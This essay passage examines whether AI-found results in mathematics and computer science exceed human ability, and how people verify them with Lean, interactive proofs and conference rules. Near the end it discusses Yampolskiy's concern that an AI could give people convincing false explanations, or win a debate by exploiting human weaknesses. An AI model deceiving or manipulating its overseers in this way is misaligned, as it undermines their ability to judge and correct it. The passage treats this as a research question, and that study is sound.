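The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn through every direction. In the plane, a thin enough needle can do this within an area as small as you like. The conjecture says that the room needed shrinks only very slowly as the needle gets thinner. People proved this for the plane in 1971 and for three dimensions in 2025, and the AI proof covers every dimension. Mathematicians had also proved local smoothing itself for waves in two dimensions by 2020. Getting from the plane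 to three dimensions took 54 years, so people might have needed a very long time to cover the rest one dimension at a time. But they might equally have found a general argument by building on the three-dimensional proof, and they had only about a year and a half to look for one.

The results that OpenAI released on 6 October are harder to judge. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results across 719 documents and complains that OpenAI did not properly attribute the ideas in them. Without proper attribution, a reader has to know the literature of each field to tell which steps were new.

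### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The strongest evidence that AI can do more than work faster than people comes from computer science, where AI showed that most experts had been wrong. Suppose you are choosing party guests from n people and have a list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". Each condition has three options, at least one of which must hold. The 3-SAT problem asks whether any guest list meets all the conditions. There are 2ⁿ possible guest lists, so trying them all takes exponential time.

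In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method takes exponential time in the worst case. People did find shortcuts, and by 2019 the best method needed about 1.307ⁿ steps. This was an enormous reduction, but each extra guest still multiplies the work by a fixed amount. If the hypothesis is true, no method can avoid this, so one that takes 2 to the power of √n steps, for example, is impossible.

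| People (n) | Every guest list, 2ⁿ | Best method by 2019, about 1.307ⁿ | A method the hypothesis ruled out, 2 to the power of √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10^15 | 650,000 | 134 |
| 100 | 10^30 | 420 billion | 1,024 |
| 200 | 10^60 | 2 × 10^23 | 18,000 |

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH (Voss, 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*). Researchers had relied on it for many claims about which other problems are too hard to solve quickly. Its failure does not settle the more famous question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

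In this case, people had spent 27 years lowering the number raised to the power of n, and most of them believed that no greater improvement was possible. This work was not bringing them closer to the answer, and more years of it might never have led to the refutation.

But if most experts believed the hypothesis, few of them can have spent long trying to refute it, so people tried less hard than the 27 years suggest. They also had no practical experience to make them doubt it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, even in the paper's better version, OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. According to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every combination only when there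 are more than 10^10000 variables. Nobody could have found such a method by experimenting with real puzzles, and it gives an AI no advantage on any puzzle that would fit in a computer.

People understood the refutation quickly. Anthropic (2026) posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* with a label saying that humans understood "some parts" of it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So the ideas were not beyond them. But like the chimpanzees that had watched a trained one, they had already been shown a method that worked. They knew that the hypothesis was false and could read how a model had refuted it, and some of them may have used AI to simplify the argument.

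The refutation is therefore the best candidate so far for something out of reach in practice, but the obstacle seems to have been a shared belief in the hypothesis rather than a lack of ability. A few stubborn people who doubted the hypothesis might have overcome that obstacle.

### An algorithm with human editors

People had come much closer to the fastest possible method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Suppose you need to connect a group of towns by cable and you know the price of each possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns. Any method has to look at every price, so none can be faster than "linear" time, which is time proportional to the number of links. The question was whether a method that makes no random choices could be that fast.

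In 1995 three computer scientists found a linear-time method that uses random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one that doesn't, and its running time exceeds linear by a factor of at most about four for any network that could exist. Two years later, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved that it was as fast as any such method could be, apart from a constant factor, though they couldn't work out how fast that was.

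On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time method that makes no random choices. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work. If the new method works by comparing prices, as the open problem required, then the 2002 method must also take linear time. People would then have had a linear-time algorithm for 24 years and lacked only the proof of its speed, which they probably could have found eventually.

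### Problems that AI has not solved

A list of AI's successes can mislead, because AI may have solved the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky argues that this concern doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, since people had named it in advance as a warning sign. That is a fair point about one problem, but AI's failures on other problems are still informative.

In September, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether mathematics was about to be "solved" in the way many people say chess has been. That has not happened yet. Yam News reported in late November that several of the seven Millennium Prize problems, chosen in 2000, remained open, including P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem in physics. These problems show that the AI systems of 2026 had limits, but they do not show a human advantage,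 since people have not solved them either.

AI had also made progress on elliptic curves, mainly by carrying a human idea further. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve there meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating such constructions gives infinitely many solutions. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the infinite families, and for this curve it is one.

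Nobody knows whether elliptic curves can have arbitrarily high rank. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, when he found a curve of rank at least 28. People didn't find one of rank at least 29 until 2024. AI did in a few months what might have taken people decades, but it used a method that people already had.

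Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. So in October 2026, leading public models still could not invent some things that people had, even within computing. The gap may not last, since these models were already behind the best ones by the end of the year. But for now the comparison with chimpanzees looks odd, because no chimpanzee has solved a problem that defeated every human while failing at things that humans do routinely.

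### Measuring AI in human hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

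If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, and a 40-year career in about three and a half years. However, METR measures each task by how long people take to do it, so a task that no person could ever finish has no length on this scale. The horizon could therefore keep doubling without showing whether AI can do anything that people can't. The Riemann hypothesis had no length either until someone proved it, and we still can't say how many hours it would have taken people without AI.

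Nobody will probably ever know whether people would have solved a problem that AI solved first. Once an AI's proof is published, people can no longer show that they would have found it without help. A company could keep an AI's proof of an open problem secret and wait to see whether people who didn't use AI could solve it. If they did, the company would learn only how many years AI had saved, and however long they failed, they might still succeed later.

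AI has found some answers years or decades before people probably would have, mostly with tools that people had made. We can't tell from these cases whether there were any answers that people could not have found in practice. We can tell even less about what people could never find in principle, because mathematicians accepted these results only after someone could check them, which rules out any answer that people had no way of checking.

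## Can people check and understand answers that they could not find?

Programs had verified an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the day after its announcement, but mathematicians were still working through it two weeks later. So people can be sure an answer is right well before they understand it.

Finding, checking, using and understanding an answer are separate abilities. Checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and engineers rely on theorems whose proofs they have never seen.

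A chimpanzee can do none of these things with a proof or the design of a rocket. In 1961 NASA sent a chimpanzee called Ham into space after training him to push levers when lights came on, but he could not have understood the rocket's blueprints or checked them for mistakes. If people can check an AI's work, or learn from it, they are much better placed than Ham was, even if they could never have produced the work themselves.

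### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about proofs that nobody can read. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe announced a short, elegant proof in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before another mathematician found a mistake in it (Quanta Magazine, *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026).

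Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of 1,482 arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that none of these arrangements can appear in it, because a four-colouring of a slightly smaller map can always be reworked to include the arrangement. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five.

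The computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem was far too long for anyone to check by hand. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) describes how the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and verify it. People who accept the theorem have to trust a computer, and they trust computers because of evidence about how they behave, much as astronomers trust a telescope. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first mathematical theorem people knew partly by experiment, and that it was open to the same kinds of error as experiments.

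Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that long calculations had always rested partly on experience, whether people or machines did them. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the four-color theorem rests partly on experience, but thought a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Kempe's proof of the theorem supports him, since any mathematician could survey it, yet nobody noticed for 11 years that it was wrong.

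*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) applies this debate to AI. It follows the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared Appel and Haken's computer to memory. Mathematicians who remember proving something earlier in the day can rely on it without first testing their memory. In the same way, Appel and Haken could rely on a program that did exactly what they would have done, only faster. A language model is different because nobody can say what reasoning its network carries out. Burge had contrasted the program with a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Duede and Davey think that a long record of being right would be a good reason to believe such a genius but would not give anyone mathematical knowledge, and they conclude the same about language models.

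Duede and Davey's solution is to have the model write out its proof in full and to check it with a program that people do understand. They argue that people can then know that the theorem is true even if nobody could ever follow the proof or the process that produced it. This seems right, but mathematicians also want to understand why a proof works. Secco and Pereira distinguish two ways of surveying a proof, which are verifying each step and seeing why the steps are enough. A program can do all the verifying without helping anyone see why the steps are enough. In March 2026 the graph theorist Carsten Thomassen and five colleagues posted a new computer proof of the four-colour theorem, with 8,202 arrangements. Thomassen told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof that doesn't use a computer.

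### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Ordinary proofs skip many steps that experts can fill in, but a Lean proof must include every step. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each one against a fixed set of logical rules. One rule, for example, allows the conclusion Q once the proof has established both P and "if P, then Q". If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the whole proof. The check doesn't depend on how clever the author was, so people can use the kernel to check proofs by an author far more intelligent than they are.

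AI now writes formal proofs faster than anyone can read them. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how tightly spheres can be packed. The proof was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. Reading that proof at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 12 years.

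People do still have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean cannot tell whether it is the one they had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years working with Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes out Fermat's last theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are natural numbers. That looks correct, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of this false version. But if a slip made a theorem easier, Lean would accept a proof of the easier theorem. About 290 of the papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

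Some statements are themselves very long. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To be sure that Axiom's system proved the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

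The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the proof exploited a mistake in the kernel and got past a week-old version of a separate checker, which had a different mistake. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. By October they were supplying four extra kernels, and the AI model Claude, under close human supervision, had proved that the method one of them uses is consistent (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A cautious user can now run all the kernels, so that a false proof would have to pass every one.

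Even a flawless check may not cover the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluids reaching infinite speed does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no program has checked.

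In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He considers himself to know a result only after he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, though, most mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they use, because they take them from colleagues they trust, a practice human mathematics has long depended on.

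A person can also grasp the plan of a proof without reading most of it, which no chimpanzee has ever done. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem follows a 1995 account of the original human proof, and he names the main intermediate results.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A prover can also convince people by answering questions, without writing out a proof. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, described interactive proofs, in which a checker with modest abilities questions a prover of unlimited ability. Because the checker chooses some of her questions at random, she doesn't have to trust the prover.

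The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. For example, a ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles each have six points with two lines at every point, but they are different graphs. To prove that two large graphs are the same, the prover only has to give the relabelling. Proving that they are different looks much harder, because even with 20 points there are about 2.4 quintillion relabellings to rule out.

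Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the checker to test the claim that two graphs are different:

1. She tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.

If the graphs are different, a strong enough prover gets this right every time. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess, however intelligent it is. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After 40 rounds it is about one in a trillion. The blind woman used the same test on her friend's red and green balls. Like her, the checker becomes sure that there is a difference without learning what it is.

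In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker can verify the answer to any kind of question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. The checker needs only a moderate amount of time and a powerful enough prover to question. "Moderate" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Earlier work had already shown that no other kind of question can be checked this way. One example is the game of Hex, in which players take turns placing stones on a board and never move them. A checker who could not work out the best moves on a huge board could still make sure that a given position is a win for White.

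Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had just found. Take the party problem again, with 100 possible guests, and suppose that an AI says how many guest lists meet all the conditions. Write a = 1 if Ann comes and a = 0 if she stays away, and treat the other guests the same way. The condition "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away" then becomes

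1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c,

which is 0 if the list breaks the condition and 1 if it doesn't. Multiplying the expressions for all the conditions gives 1 for an acceptable list and 0 for any other, so the number of acceptable lists is the sum of this product over all 2¹⁰⁰ lists.

Nobody could add that up. But the checker can ask the prover for a formula that contains only a, with the sum over all the other guests already done. She works out the formula for a = 0 and for a = 1 and makes sure that the results add up to the number the AI gave. Then she replaces a with a random number from an enormous range and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there, this time leaving b open. If the original number was wrong, a formula that passes her test must be wrong too. A wrong formula agrees with the right one at only a few values of a, so her random choice almost certainly leaves the prover with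 another false claim to defend. After 100 rounds every guest has a number, and she can work out the last value herself. If no guest appears in more than ten conditions and she chooses from at least 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the chance of missing a false answer is less than one in 10²⁷. (All the sums use remainders after division by a large prime, which stops the numbers from growing too long.)

The checker can catch a prover of any intelligence in a lie, so it is in a very different position from a chimpanzee faced with a rocket design. But in the party example, an honest prover has to do sums with about 10³⁰ terms, which may be too many for any real AI. The method also works only for questions that somebody can state exactly, so people could not use it to check a claim that a new constitution would last, or a theory of which animals are conscious.

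### Learning from AlphaZero

Chess and Go are good places to look for evidence about understanding, because programs play both games far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters some of AlphaZero's chess ideas. They searched its neural network for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another program could learn from examples of it. Then they turned the best examples into puzzles.

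Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles before trying new ones based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
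| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, but the numbers are very small, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The study also had no comparison group that took the second test without studying AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles.

The players' comments are also useful evidence. In one line of play, AlphaZero would give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, because a weak pawn would leave Black's king exposed. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle chose a more natural move, but could explain afterwards why AlphaZero's was better. He solved none of the four puzzles based on that idea before studying it, and two of four new ones afterwards. The players did not grasp another idea, about playing for space while behind in material. One of them found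 AlphaZero's move before studying the idea, then missed it in a similar position afterwards.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their results support this only for the ideas they selected. They had discarded any idea that another program failed to learn, and people would probably find those the hardest.

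In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that the programs play. Still, people who had studied the game all their lives learned something from a machine that they had not found themselves. They still play worse than the programs, so they must have learned only part of what makes the programs strong.

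### Explanations that nobody could follow

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He imagines a program that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. People can follow an explanation that lists only the two most important facts, but it is inaccurate because the other 98 also counted. Giving all the weights in the program's network would be accurate but would tell people almost nothing.

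He supports this with a fact about data compression. There are fewer short strings of 0s and 1s than long ones, so most long strings have no shorter description. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. If a decision depends on information like this, any complete account of the decision will be about as long as the information.

Yampolskiy makes a good argument about how an AI reached a decision. But people often want to know only whether the decision is right, and explaining that can take much less. He mentions a chess program whose explanation for sacrificing its queen is that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. People can verify that without seeing all the other lines the program considered. A proof also leaves out the ideas that its author tried and gave up.

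Yampolskiy also predicts that people won't be able to understand any concept that requires an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. An IQ score measures how someone compares with other people. On the usual scale, about one person in 10²³ would score 250, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. So an IQ of 250 has no clear meaning, and we can't use it to say which ideas would be too hard.

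Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when he points to limits on memory and attention. Some short theorems have only extremely long proofs, as Gödel pointed out in 1936. If an AI found such a proof, the proof checker Lean could confirm it as long as a computer could hold it, but there might be no short version that anyone could understand. People would then have the true theory without an intuitive grasp of it, as they perhaps do with quantum mechanics. Yampolskiy grants that people could "theoretically, given infinite time" follow what a superintelligence follows, so the explanations he describes are out of reach only in practice.

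Yampolskiy's most worrying point is that an AI that understood people well could give them false explanations that they would find convincing. The proof checker Lean gives good protection against this in mathematics, but nothing like it exists for advice about wars or economies. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a partial substitute, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won. They hoped that a person could recognise a flaw once an opponent had pointed it out. Yampolskiy finds it surprising that anyone would deliberately expose people to competing explanations from AIs, because the AIs might win by exploiting human weaknesses. Which side is right probably depends on the question. An honest AI has a big advantage if the judge can look up the disputed fact, but the more persuasive AI may win if the question requires judgement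 that takes years of experience to develop.

### Authors who do not understand their papers

Some people already publish results from AI that they do not understand, often because they have never studied the subject. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, changed its rules for 2027 because of this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to produce a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worried that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

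Authors may now submit at most five papers each, and the papers are public and carry their names. Every paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video of at least one author explaining it. Authors can use AI to prepare their slides, but they have to give the talk themselves. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. So the conference could reject a correct solution to an open problem because none of its authors could explain it.

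Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that the videos will show whether at least one author understands each paper. He worries that they may also disadvantage non-native English speakers. Despite the limit of five papers, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

The video rule assumes that authors can understand an AI's result if they make the effort, and the videos were due only two weeks after the papers. That assumption is reasonable so far, since researchers simplified the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis within days. If capable authors began to fail this test regularly, despite working hard on correct proofs, that would be some of the first direct evidence that AI's ideas were getting too difficult for people.

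People may run out of time to read AI's work long before the work becomes too difficult for them. Hales mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, whose founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. If 100,000 mathematicians divided those lines equally and each read one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, they would need about nine and a half years.
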